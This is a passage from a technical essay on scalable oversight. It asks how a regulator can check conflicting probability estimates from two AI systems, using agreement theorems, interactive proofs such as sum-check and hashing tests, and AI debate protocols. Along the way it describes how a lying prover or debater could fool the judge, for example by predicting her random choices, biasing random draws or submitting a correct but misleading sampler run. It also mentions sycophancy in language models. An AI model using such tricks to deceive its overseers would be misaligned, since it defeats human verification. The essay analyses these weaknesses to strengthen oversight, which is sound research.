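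Aaronson argues that without these subroutines, it is hard to see how the agents could estimate anything even before they started talking. He does not assume that they can also reason about each other's estimates as messages accumulate. The point of the theorem is to prove that they can. He finds it more debatable that Alice can sample from Bob's distribution, but compares this to how people routinely work out what someone else might be thinking.

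That is a fair defence of what he set out to prove. The result removes one possible obstacle to agreement, since talking need not become harder as the agents know more, but it doesn't make either agent's own inference easier. The assumption is harmless in a network of low treewidth, where sampling from the posterior is feasible, but there the two systems could have computed the answer directly.

### Calibration instead of full rationality

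*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces Bayesian rationality with a much weaker requirement, calibration, which means that stated probabilities match long-run frequencies. Among the drugs to which a calibrated system gives a 0.8 probability of being safe, 80% are safe. The theorem requires a stronger version, conversation calibration, in which the frequencies must still match in each round of the conversation when the cases are grouped by the other party's latest estimate. So if the first system gives 0.2 and the second responds with 0.8, about 80% of the drugs that prompt this exchange must be safe.

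Each day in a long series, the two parties get a new case, exchange predictions until they agree, and then learn the outcome. If both are conversation-calibrated and the series is long enough, they agree within ε after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. This matches Aaronson's bound under a much weaker assumption, and Collina and colleagues show that Bayesians with a correct prior satisfy that assumption as a special case. If the prediction is a list of d numbers, the bound rises to d/(ε²δ). If the parties only name the action they favour, it falls to 1/(εδ), which for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 means 200 rounds instead of 2,000.

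An example shows how calibration forces agreement. Suppose 80% of the drugs are safe among those for which the first system predicts 0.2 and the second then predicts 0.8. The first system's mean squared error is 0.52 and the second's is 0.16. The difference is 0.36, the square of the gap between their predictions. Every round in which the parties are far apart therefore reduces the error by a definite amount, and since the error can't fall below zero, there can't be many such rounds. For the same reason, the final predictions are more accurate on average than either party's first ones, and longer conversations bring larger gains.

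None of this requires sampling from a posterior. Collina and colleagues give an efficient method for turning any predictive model into one that stays approximately conversation-calibrated, whoever the other party is. But the method learns from outcomes, so it needs many similar cases and a reliable way to find out what happened in each. A drug regulator, for example, may wait years to learn whether a drug was safe. For a single case with no such record, the guarantee of agreement applies only to Bayesians who share a prior.

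Calibration also falls well short of exact inference. Suppose each day's case is a formula network in which E has occurred, half of the formulas have no solution, and the rest have exactly one. The true posterior is then 0 on half of the days and 1/2 on the others, so A = 1 on a quarter of the days overall. A system that answers 0.25 every day is perfectly calibrated, yet it is wrong by 0.25 every time. Two systems that both do this are conversation-calibrated and agree immediately. (A later section considers estimates that no feasible opponent could tell from the truth.)

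Language models do not reliably state calibrated probabilities when asked. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) gave two agents different views of the same maze and had them exchange messages before choosing a move. Pretrained language models often did no better when they stated their probabilities than when they only proposed moves. Calibrating the probabilities consistently improved the decisions.

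### Agreement without a common prior

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) drops the assumption of a common prior and considers N agents, human and artificial, who must agree on M questions to within ε. On some problems, any protocol needs at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits of communication. This is a burden when there are very many questions or agents. For two systems and one question it is only a few bits, so it does not prevent them from settling the dispute over the drug.

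Agreement takes more communication when the agents have different priors. Nayebi's algorithm first has the agents build a common prior, which for two agents and one question can take a number of messages proportional to D, the number of possible states. With hundreds of yes-or-no unknowns, no conversation could be that long. For a natural class of protocols in which each bit of a message has a limited effect on beliefs, a lower bound also includes D multiplied by the distance between the priors, a term that disappears when the priors are the same. These lower bounds apply even to agents with unlimited computing power, so they concern disagreements over priors, and we can learn little from them about disagreements over computation.

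Nayebi also analyses agents with limited computing power. They can evaluate the quantity in any state and sample from unconditional distributions, such as each other's priors. In the formula network, they would therefore have to use rejection sampling, which takes extremely long. In a related result, Nayebi proves that for some priors, any protocol based on unconditional sampling needs a number of draws exponential in D. For two agents with a common prior and very loose targets, the general upper bound on computation is a number with about 19 trillion digits. That bound is for one algorithm, and a better one might need far less.

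*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of this work, treats AI debate as the special case in which the two debaters must agree exactly. This does not fit debate well, because the debaters can disagree to the end as long as the judge picks the right winner.

### Agreement and truth

Aaronson says his protocols are about agreement between the agents, whether or not they are right. Two agents who ignore all their evidence and both answer 1/2 agree before exchanging any messages, which is why he requires them to make a good-faith effort to reason like Bayesians. The bound also suggests that agents can agree without being accurate. For a typical quantity that depends on everything Alice and Bob know, they can agree on an estimate without exchanging a number of bits proportional to the length of their information, but they need to exchange that much to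 estimate its actual value to within 1/10.

Even honest agents with perfect arithmetic can agree on the wrong decision. In an example from Shi and colleagues, Alice and Bob hold different pieces of evidence and can say only which of two actions they favour. In one case, Alice's evidence gives the first action a probability of 0.7 of being right, so she names it. Bob combines her answer with his own evidence, gets 0.55 and names the same action. He would have named it whatever his evidence was, so Alice learns nothing from his answer and repeats hers. If they had exchanged probabilities, she would have worked out Bob's evidence from his 0.55 and arrived at 0.45, which favours the other action. With these settings, agents who exchange only actions make a different choice in a quarter of cases than someone with all the evidence would.

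Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, show how poor a decision two agents can agree on. They study games in which Alice and Bob observe different things and share a reward between −1 and 1 that depends on the action taken. In some games where a perfect decision requires only c bits of communication, the agents agree on an action at once but earn no more than 2^(−c/2), which is about 0.03 for c = 10. Agents who talk until their choice will never change again are guaranteed at least 2^(−c/2), but this can take a number of rounds proportional to the number of possible observations.

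Bedaywi and colleagues also look for a good protocol without aiming at agreement. Their algorithm merges observations into a few groups, chosen so that any short conversation earns almost the same reward in the simplified game as in the original. It then searches the simplified game for a good protocol. If c bits are enough to reach some level of reward, the algorithm comes close to that level with a number of bits exponential in c. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can avoid such a blow-up when decisions must be perfect. The algorithm takes the possible observations as an explicit list and runs in time polynomial in the list's length. In a model with hundreds of unknowns, that list can be exponentially long, so this result doesn't get around the hardness of inference either.

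For the regulator, the value of agreement between the two systems therefore depends on how they reached it. Agreement is reassuring if both have a record of calibrated predictions on similar drugs, and more so if they used different methods. It means much less if they learned from the same data and so may share the same errors, or if one tends to shift its answer towards whatever it was just told. Shi and colleagues include this kind of sycophancy in their model of distorted reports because researchers have documented it in language models.

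Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice, having heard him, says 90%. Aaronson shows that if both are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next figure to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, but she should not be able to predict that it will fall short of hers. Cowen and Hanson observe that real people do predictably fall short in this way. If the regulator can always predict that the second system will move up slightly from 0.2 but stay well below 0.8, that system is not treating the first system's figure as a Bayesian would.

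If the two systems still disagree after all this, and both use the same records and the same model, she knows that at least one has made a mistake. Only one posterior is correct, so if their figures are 0.6 apart, at least one must be off by 0.3 or more. She can detect the mistake without computing any probability herself, though she can't tell which system made it. Ordering the systems to keep talking until they agree could leave her worse off, because one might give way without correcting anything, and she would lose the evidence of a mistake.

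## How a judge can check a probability it cannot compute

Step 5 of the sceptical argument follows from premise 4 only if a judge has to be able to produce a result in order to check it, but a judge can often check a result without being able to produce it. *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) gives the example of Arthur, who wants to find out whether Marla can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. He pours the drinks into unmarked cups out of her sight, chooses at random which goes on the left, and asks her to taste them and say which is which. If she is right 50 times in a row, he can believe her even if he can't taste the difference himself, because someone who was guessing would manage that about once in 10^15 attempts.

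### Certificates

The simplest check is a certificate, a short, easily checked proof that the answer to an NP problem is "yes". In the formula network, where s solutions of F give a posterior of s/(s + 1), one solution proves that the posterior is at least 1/2. Four different solutions prove at least 0.8, and 99 prove at least 0.99.

Solutions can only establish that the posterior is high. There is no known proof of comparable length that the posterior is 0. Certified model counters offer a partial remedy. These programs count the solutions of a formula and write a proof of the count, which a small separate program can check line by line. But the proof records how the counter divided up the possible settings of the variables, and its length can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

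### Sum-check

A judge can do better by asking questions. In an interactive proof, she questions a single prover, which may have unlimited computing power and may lie. Completeness means an honest prover can convince her of a true claim with high probability. Soundness means no prover has more than a small chance of convincing her of a false one. Her questions have to be partly random, because a prover that could predict them all could write down the whole conversation in advance, and the transcript would be an ordinary certificate. Arora and Barak show that without randomness, interactive proofs work only for problems in NP.

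The sum-check protocol is an interactive proof for the number of solutions. Take F = (x1 or x2) and x3, which has three solutions, so that the posterior in its formula network is 3/4. The judge first turns F into a polynomial. "And" becomes multiplication, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab, which gives

g(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 + x2 − x1x2) x3.

When the variables are zeros and ones, g is 1 if the setting satisfies F and 0 if it doesn't, so adding up g over all eight settings gives the number of solutions. The polynomial also has a value when the variables are other numbers, such as 5 or 7, and the protocol depends on this. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime, here 101, so −46 and 55 count as the same number.

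The prover claims that the sum is 3. It first sends the sum of g over the four settings of x2 and x3, with x1 left as a variable X, which is X + 1. At X = 0 this is 1, the number of solutions with x1 = 0, and at X = 1 it is 2, the number with x1 = 1. The judge checks that the two add up to 3. She then picks a random number, 5, and substitutes it for X to get 6. The prover now has to show that g adds up to 6 over the settings of x2 and x3 when x1 is 5. Each further round removes another variable in the same way.

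| Round | Prover's message | Judge's check | Random point | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X + 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 − 4X | 5 + 1 = 6 | 7 | −23 |
| 3 | −23X | 0 − 23 = −23 | 2 | −46 |

At the end no variables are left, so the judge herself substitutes 5, 7 and 2 into the original polynomial g. She gets (5 + 7 − 35) × 2 = −46, which matches the last claim, so she accepts the count. She has evaluated g only once and has not tried any of the eight settings.

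Now suppose the prover claims that there are four solutions. The honest message X + 1 would fail the first check, so the prover has to send something else, perhaps 2X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, which here is X = 0, so the prover has another false claim to defend unless the judge picks 0. If she picks 5 again, it has to defend 11 when the correct value is 6. It can keep sending messages that pass the checks, such as 5 + X and then 12X, but with the same random points its final claim is 24, and the judge rejects it because she computes −46.

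The prover could cheat undetected if it knew the judge's random choices in advance. The message 57X + 24 also has values that add up to 4 (modulo 101), and at X = 5 it equals 6, the correct value. A prover that expected her to pick 5 could send this message and then answer the remaining questions honestly.

In general, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most the sum of the polynomial's degrees in each variable, divided by the size of the prime (Katz, *ZK Proofs*). In this example, that is 3/101, or about 3%. A large enough prime makes the error negligible. Arora and Barak choose a prime above 2^n for a formula with n variables. With 300 variables and 1,000 clauses of three variables each, their bound puts the error below one in 10^84.

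The same method can check a posterior in any Bayesian network of yes-or-no variables. P(E) is a sum of products of table entries, and each table can be written as a small polynomial. For example, if a drug (d) raises the probability of liver damage from 0.1 to 0.8, the entry for damage is 0.1 + 0.7d. Multiplying by 10 makes the coefficients whole numbers. The judge runs sum-check once on P(H and E) and once on P(E), then divides the first result by the second. This works for low posteriors as well as high ones, so a system can now prove that a posterior is 0.

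The problem is how much the prover must compute. For a formula with 300 variables, its first message is a sum over 2^299 settings, or about 10^90. Arora and Barak describe it as an open problem whether a weaker prover would suffice. Sum-check therefore lets a system that already has the exact answer convince others, but neither of the regulator's systems has that answer for a hard network. The protocol is more useful for networks of intermediate difficulty. With a treewidth of 40, exact inference needs tables of about 2 trillion entries, which a data centre can handle but the regulator's laptop cannot.

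Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992), in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, introduced the algebraic technique behind sum-check and applied it to a matrix quantity called the permanent. They write that theorists had generally believed interactive proofs could do little more than ordinary certificates. Adi Shamir soon extended the technique to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Interactive proofs cannot go further, because that much memory is enough to work out the prover's best strategy, so IP, the class of problems with interactive proofs, equals PSPACE.

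### Choosing between two estimates

The regulator may not need an exact count. If she only has to choose between 0.8 and 0.2, she can use a test that requires much less of the prover.

The original formula network can't have a posterior between 0 and 1/2, so it needs a small change. Let F have 40 variables. As before, the evidence E is true if A = 1 and the bits X satisfy F. When A = 0, E now requires only that ten particular bits of X are ones. The other 30 bits are free, so 2^30 combinations with A = 0 fit the evidence, and

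P(A = 1 | E) = s / (s + 2^30).

Alice says that F has 2^32 solutions, which gives 0.8. Bob says that it has 2^28, which gives 0.2. Listing four billion solutions would be tedious, and the test needs only one at a time:

1. The judge makes up 30 random parity checks on the 40 bits, like the ten in the earlier example with a solver.
2. She decides at random which answer, odd or even, each check must give.
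3. Alice has to produce a solution of F that gives all 30 required answers.
4. The judge confirms that it satisfies F and gives those answers.

The 30 checks form a hash function that maps each 40-bit setting to a 30-bit string. The required answers are the target string, which any given setting matches with probability 2^−30. The hash is also pairwise independent, meaning that two given settings both match the target with probability 2^−30 × 2^−30.

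If Bob is right, the average number of solutions that hit the target is 2^28/2^30, or 1/4, so the chance that Alice has one to present is at most 1/4. If Alice is right, the average is 4. Pairwise independence keeps the variance at 4 or less, so by Chebyshev's inequality the chance that no solution hits the target is at most 4/4², or 1/4. Alice can therefore succeed with probability at least 3/4. If the judge repeats the test 21 times with fresh checks and goes by the majority, the chance of picking the wrong side is less than 1% in either case.

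Goldwasser and Sipser (1986), in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, used a test of this kind to show that the judge loses little by letting the prover see her coin tosses. Stockmeyer (1985), in *On Approximation Algorithms for #P*, had studied how to approximate the number of solutions. Trevisan's *Counting Problems* (2010) combines the two ideas. A procedure that can tell whether a formula has at least 2^(k+1) solutions or fewer than 2^k, applied for each k in turn, gives an estimate of the count within a factor of two.

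#### What Alice has to be able to do

At this size the judge hardly needs Alice, because random sampling can distinguish the two claims. One setting in 256 is a solution if Alice is right and one in 4,096 if Bob is, so 10,000 random settings would include about 39 solutions in the first case and about two in the second. But suppose F has 300 variables, and 270 particular bits must be ones when A = 0. The formula for the posterior and the two claims stay the same, but a random setting is now a solution with a probability of about 10^−81 at best, so the judge has no realistic chance of finding one by sampling. The test still works, with 30 parity checks and one solution to verify in each round.

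Alice's task has become much harder, since about 2^270 settings satisfy the parity checks alone. She needs a satisfiability solver that can handle F with the 30 parity checks added. The judge doesn't need a solver here, whereas in the method that Chakraborty and colleagues analysed, the person who wants the estimate has to run one.

This is still much less than sum-check requires. A perfect NP solver is enough to estimate a count. Trevisan explains that exact counting would solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, an endless series of classes built on top of NP, and most theorists think an NP solver alone can't do that. So the dispute can have a winner even if neither side could ever compute the posterior exactly.

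Closer estimates are harder to separate. If Bob had said 0.7, he would be claiming 7/3 × 2^30 solutions, and Alice's claim would be only 1.7 times as large. Trevisan's remedy joins several copies of F with "and", giving each copy its own variables. If F has s solutions, k copies have s^k, so the ratio between the two claims grows with every copy. Six copies are enough to separate 0.8 from 0.7. Separating 0.80 from 0.79 takes 46 copies, and Alice then has to solve a formula with 13,800 variables.

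#### When Alice fails, or both are wrong

A win for Alice is stronger evidence than a win for Bob. If Alice keeps producing solutions, the judge can be confident that F has more than 2^28 of them, however she found them and whatever her motives. If she fails, F may have too few solutions, or her solver may not be good enough. A win for Bob is therefore only as reliable as the judge's belief that Alice could have found the solutions if they existed.

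Bob has no equally good test. He could try to prove that many settings do not satisfy F, because he can show this for each setting individually. But with 300 variables, he would have to distinguish 2^300 − 2^28 such settings from 2^300 − 2^32, and the ratio of these numbers is so close to 1 that no feasible number of copies would separate them.

Both figures may also be wrong. Sudan and Glasser (2007), in *6.841 Advanced Complexity Theory*, present the hashing test as a promise problem, meaning that it guarantees an answer only if the count is at least one number or below another, much smaller one. In this network, though, the test usually gives a sensible result between those numbers too. If p is the true posterior and Alice can find a solution whenever one exists, her chance of success in each round is at least p and at most p/(1 − p). Alice is therefore more likely to win when p is above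 1/2, and Bob is when p is below 1/3. In both ranges, the likely winner's figure is closer to the truth. Between 1/3 and 1/2, Bob's figure is closer, but either player may be the more likely winner.

The verdict means only that one estimate is better than the other. If the true posterior is 0.99, Alice will win nearly every round, and a regulator who then wrote down 0.8 would be off by 0.19. The regulator could then ask whether Alice can also defend 0.95.

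### When human judgment replaces the formula

Real disputes often depend on human judgments, which theorists model as an oracle. A result relativizes if it stays true when all parties can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is.

Sum-check doesn't relativize, because at the end of the protocol the judge has to evaluate g at 5, 7 and 2, and to do that she needs to see how F is built. A doctor can say whether a patient who took the drug, doesn't drink and has a normal scan probably has liver damage, but not what follows if the answers to those three questions are 5, 7 and 2 instead of yes or no. The judge could reconstruct a suitable polynomial by asking about all eight combinations of yes and no, but 300 questions would have 2^300 combinations.

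Lund and colleagues noted that their result does not relativize. Lance Fortnow, one of the four authors, had earlier built an oracle with Michael Sipser relative to which some claims of the form "there is no solution" have no interactive proof. Benny Chor and others later proved the same for an oracle that answers at random. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) cite the view of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team that an interactive proof must relativize to be useful for AI safety, and note that debate's reach to PSPACE does relativize. Their paper also gives a single-prover protocol for oracles that are low-degree polynomials, in which the judge asks the oracle only one question. A doctor's judgment can't be converted into that form, though a database can.

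The hashing test uses F only to check whether a particular setting satisfies it. A person could make that check, so human judgment can replace the formula. Chaidos, Kiayias and colleagues make this point in *Approximate Lower Bound Arguments* about their more efficient versions of the test, which they say could rely on human judges weighing evidence.

Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports of adverse events. Alice says that an expert would attribute 1,600 of them to the drug, and Bob says no more than 100. An expert reading reports at random would find one of Alice's about once in every 60 reports. In Chaidos and colleagues' scheme, Alice instead sends the expert a short sequence of reports that passes a rare test based on a public hash function. She can almost certainly build such a sequence if she has 1,600 suitable reports, and almost certainly can't if she has only 100. For an error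 of about one in a million on either side, the expert has to read only six reports, give or take a small constant, and no scheme could use fewer than about five.

Because Alice chooses what the expert reads, the expert's mistakes matter more than they would in a random sample. Suppose Bob is right, but the expert would wrongly attribute 2% of the other 99,900 reports to the drug. Then 1,998 unrelated reports would pass along with the 100 real ones, and Alice could win by selecting from them. The test measures how many reports the expert *would accept*. If the expert's judgment defines what is correct, as most formal analyses assume, this is also the number of real ones. Otherwise, the judge needs a limit on how often the check passes a false claim, whatever strategy the prover uses. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* requires such a limit for every check, and a low average error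 rate on ordinary reports doesn't provide it.

Sum-check done by hand has the opposite weakness, since a single slip can make the judge reject a true claim. A person who gets each round right 99.9% of the time has only a 74% chance of completing 300 rounds without a mistake. A program can do this arithmetic, but it can't replace the expert's reading of the reports.

### A limit on what one prover can do

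The hashing test saves the judge from examining every setting, but she still has to evaluate F in full for each solution Alice presents. If one evaluation takes 1,000 human judgments, she needs 1,000 for every solution. As in the caffeine review, she would rather let the prover predict the expert's answers and then confirm the result herself with a few questions.

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no protocol with a single prover lets a judge verify every t-step computation that uses an oracle while asking the oracle a number of questions that grows more slowly than t. In the random oracle model (ROM), the oracle gives a random answer to each new question and repeats that answer if asked again. The result holds even if the judge can question the prover over several rounds, only needs protection against cheats with limited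 computing power, and is willing to be wrong up to a third of the time.

A simplified case shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose an expert would answer "yes" or "no" for each of 1,000 records, and the claim is that the number of "yes" answers is even. Suppose also that under some protocol, the judge accepts a true claim at least 2/3 of the time and a false one at most 1/3 of the time.

1. Start with answers for which the claim is true, and an honest prover. The judge accepts with probability at least 2/3.
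2. Change the expert's answer on record 417. The number of "yes" answers is now odd, so the claim is false.
3. A dishonest prover can behave exactly as the honest one did before the change. The judge then sees exactly what she saw before unless she asks the expert about record 417.
4. Her chance of accepting has to drop by at least 1/3, so she must ask about record 417 at least 1/3 of the time.

The same reasoning applies to each of the other 999 records, so she has to ask about at least 333 of them on average. Sum-check can't help her, because it needs a formula for the expert's answers and there isn't one.

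This example is extreme in that a single answer can reverse the conclusion. Many computations are more robust, and Chen and colleagues' protocols, covered in a later section, rely on this. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proposes another solution, in which the oracle digitally signs each answer. The prover can then show the judge the signed answers, and she can check that they are genuine without asking the oracle again. This suits a laboratory that signs its test results, provided the judge trusts it to sign only genuine ones. It helps less when the answers come from a human expert, because the prover can't forge the expert's signature on a predicted answer. The expert would have to judge and sign all 1,000 records, which is the work the regulator hoped to avoid, though any number of later judges could reuse the signed answers.

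Chiesa and colleagues also list the assumption behind debate, that one of two opposing provers is honest. In the example, Alice would have to state an answer for every record. If she got record 417 wrong, Bob could point to it, and the judge would have to ask the expert about only that record.

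## What the debate theorems assume about debaters and judge

Bob can point to record 417 only if he has worked out what the expert would say about it. Every debate theorem makes an assumption like this about what the debaters can work out, and another about what the judge gets right. Asking whether a given posterior exceeds 1/2 is enough to compare the theorems. In the 300-variable network used for the hashing test, the posterior is s/(s + 2^30), where s is the number of solutions of F. It exceeds 1/2 exactly when F has more than 2^30 (about a billion) solutions.

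### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play in a debate gives the right answer. Optimal play means that a debater who can win always makes a winning move. The proof turns the problem into a game on a quantified formula:

∃x0 ∀x1 ∃x2 ... H(q, x0, x1, x2, ...)

Here q is the question and H is the judge's check. The formula means that there is a statement x0 such that, for every reply x1, there is a statement x2, and so on, such that the judge accepts. Alice picks the statements marked "there is" and Bob picks those marked "for every". Alice can win whatever Bob says if the formula is true, and Bob can do the same if it is false. Every PSPACE problem has a formula of this kind whose length is polynomial in the size of the question.

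This covers exact inference because a program can count solutions by running through all the settings and keeping a tally, which for F takes only about 600 bits of memory. Alice claims that the final tally is above 2^30 and states what the memory contains halfway through the run. Bob says which half contains an error, and Alice then states what the memory contains at the midpoint of that half. They repeat this for a little over 300 rounds, until only one step of the program is left, and the judge checks that step. In the formula, "there is" covers Alice's midpoints and "for every" covers Bob's choices.

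Irving and colleagues also describe a more direct protocol for counting, which they illustrate with prime numbers. Suppose the formula F is "a and b and c", which has one solution, and Alice claims it has two.

1. Alice says that one solution has a = no and the other has a = yes. Bob disputes the one with a = no.
2. Alice says that this solution has b = yes. Bob disputes that.
3. Alice says that it also has c = yes, which leaves a single setting.
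4. The judge checks a = no, b = yes, c = yes. It doesn't satisfy F, so Alice loses.

The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and evaluate F once, on ordinary yes-or-no values. A person could therefore do the evaluation, which is impossible in sum-check.

Bob's choices were easy because there were only three variables. With 300, he must first know which of two counts is wrong, each covering 2^299 settings. If Alice knew the true counts and put the whole error into one half every time, a Bob who chose at random would have a 2^−300 chance of following the error to the end. Irving and colleagues propose training the debaters against copies of themselves, which would keep them equally strong. But two equally strong debaters may both be unable to compute the counts. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters who play almost optimally would still try to be honest and would only miss some arguments,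 but they concede that this hope is far from a solid argument.

The theorem shows that step 5 of the sceptical argument doesn't follow from premise 4 alone, because a judge can settle a dispute over a posterior she could never compute. But the theorem assumes the debaters have an ability that, by premises 1 and 2, no feasible system has.

### How little the judge has to read

A debate of 300 rounds, with numbers hundreds of bits long, is a lot for a person to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect to decide correctly. They still assume unlimited debaters, and prove that a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem in PSPACE, where n is the length of the input. If the judge may also have some fixed advice for each input length, the problems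 that can be decided with this many bits are exactly those in the class PSPACE/poly.

In the proof, the debaters also argue about the judging. Any fixed procedure for judging can be written as a circuit of simple logic gates. After the ordinary debate, Alice writes down the output of every gate in that circuit. Bob then gives the number of one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's number and three of Alice's bits, the gate's output and its two inputs, which comes to log2(m) + 3 bits for a circuit with m gates.

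Judging the counting debate for 300 variables takes roughly a million gates, so reading 23 bits would be enough. The method is also close to the best possible. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each based on the ones before it, can reach at most 2^k different bits of the input. If all n input bits can matter, she must be able to reach every one, so she needs to read at least log2(n) bits. Letting her choose at random lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

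Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is, but that figure is the lower bound. If judging the original debate took 10^12 gates, their construction would use 43 queries, which is still very few.

The judge's reading time is therefore not the bottleneck for a hard posterior. Alice and Bob still have to count solutions among 2^300 settings, and the theorem doesn't limit how much computation that takes. No one yet knows how many queries the judge would need if the debaters had limited computing power.

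### Debaters who can only redo the computation

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, start from a feasible computation of T steps, some of which need human judgment. They require the honest debater to win using on the order of T log T steps, only slightly more than the computation takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments must not grow with T.

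The basic protocol is short:

1. Alice writes out every step of the computation, predicting what a person would say wherever it calls for a human judgment.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

If Alice's final answer is false, at least one of her steps doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and Bob can find it by running the computation himself. If all her steps are correct, Bob has no error to point to. Extra computing power doesn't help the liar, because the instructions determine what each step should be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had in mind tasks such as drafting contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and no human expert has time to check every passage.

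How much this helps the regulator depends on the computation the debaters have to write out. For the network with a treewidth of 40, one data centre could write out the whole calculation and another could check it, and the regulator would only have to check one disputed multiplication. For a network where the best known method is to try all 2^300 settings, the debaters could write out no more than a negligible fraction of the calculation.

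A version with a witness helps with some of the hard cases. A witness is a proposed solution that a person could verify given enough time. To prove that F has more than 2^30 solutions, Alice could list 2^30 + 1 different ones in numerical order, which takes about 40 gigabytes. Bob would point to any entry that doesn't satisfy F or is out of order, and the judge would check only that entry. The theorem accounts for the work of verifying the list but not of finding it, so if F has enough solutions but Alice can't find them, she has nothing to submit. If the threshold were 2^200, the list would be too long to write down.

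Keeping the workload limited requires the whole argument to exist in a form that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system may need far fewer steps than a person would need to follow its reasoning. For example, if the human-checkable version squared the number of steps, a million steps would become a trillion. The natural remedy is to write out only the parts that Bob disputes, and to break those down further. However, this is vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, where neither debater can find the flaw. The next section covers these arguments.

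Chiesa and colleagues show that a debate with an efficient honest opponent can be converted into a single-prover argument with the same guarantees. They use this to extend an impossibility result about privacy to debate, showing that such a debate cannot, in general, hide the witness from the opponent and the judge together. A company could not rely on this kind of debate to prove its drug safe while keeping its data confidential.

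### When human answers vary

People asked the same question often disagree, so the theory also needs to allow for random answers. If 75% of experts would attribute a certain case of liver damage to the drug, a human-judgment oracle answers "yes" with probability 0.75.

Randomness gives a debater a new way to lie, a problem that Irving and colleagues had noticed and left open. If a simulation requires 100 tosses of a fair coin, Alice could report heads every time. Bob cannot point to a false step because each toss is plausible on its own, but the whole sequence has a probability of 2^−100.

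In the doubly-efficient protocol, Alice therefore states only the probability of each answer, and the debaters draw the answer together. Each names a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and drop any whole part. If Alice names 0.62 and Bob names 0.81, the sum is 1.43, which becomes 0.43. This is below 0.75, Alice's stated probability of "yes", so the answer is "yes". As long as one of them chooses at random, the other can't bias the result. Bob can still challenge the stated probability, in which case the judge puts that question to many people and compares how often they answer "yes" with Alice's figure.

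Errors in the stated probabilities may each be too small for the judge to notice but still add up. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if every human answer's probability changes by at most δ, the probability of the final result changes by less than K times δ.

- The program picks one of the 1,000 questions at random and reports the answer. Changing every probability by 0.001 changes the result by at most 0.001, so K is about 1.
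- The program reports "yes" only if all 1,000 answers are "yes". If each has a probability of 0.999, the result is "yes" 37% of the time. At 0.998 it is "yes" only 14% of the time, so K is above 200.

The judge needs a number of human answers proportional to K². This saves effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T, so it saves none for the program that requires unanimity.

Even for K = 1, the constants in the proof are large. The judge has to detect an error of 1/600 in a probability, and the protocol as written has her collect about 20 million answers to the disputed question. This number is constant only in the sense that it doesn't grow with the length of the computation, and a tighter analysis might need far fewer answers. A single debate guarantees only that the judge accepts a true claim with a probability of at least 3/5 and a false one with a probability of at most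 2/5, so 99% reliability takes a majority vote over about 130 debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalised a version of this theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

### A correct procedure with a wrong answer

Once a debate can handle random steps, the debaters can argue about a sampling algorithm, which is how real systems would usually estimate a posterior that is hard to compute. The debate then establishes that the algorithm ran correctly, but not that its output is close to the posterior.

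Suppose two groups of explanations fit the trial data equally well. In the first group, the laboratory's samples were sound, and the drug is safe in 99% of the explanations by weight. In the second, the samples were contaminated, and the drug is safe in 1%. The true posterior probability that the drug is safe is 0.5, the average of the two. The systems agree to estimate it with a Markov chain, a step-by-step sampler like the two Gibbs samplers that got stuck in the formula network. This chain crosses between the groups about once in a billion steps. Alice starts it in the first group and runs it for a million steps. It has about a 99.9% chance of staying there the whole time, and she reports a figure close to 0.99.

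Every step in Alice's transcript is correct, so Bob searches it and finds no error. Under the protocol Alice wins, and the judge concludes that the posterior exceeds 1/2. Bob could have started the same chain in the second group, reported 0.01 and won a debate about his own run.

Bob's natural reply is that the chain hasn't run long enough. *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* (Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel, 2010) proves that this can be very hard to determine. The problem is to tell whether a chain's distribution is close to its long-run distribution after t steps or still far from it after some multiple of t, given a correct upper limit on how long the chain takes to converge. For a given starting point, this is SZK-hard, which means that a fast method would solve a whole class of problems believed to have none. If the chain has to converge from every starting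 point, the problem is coNP-hard. Without the upper limit, it is PSPACE-complete. These results apply to every diagnostic test, including the ones statisticians commonly run.

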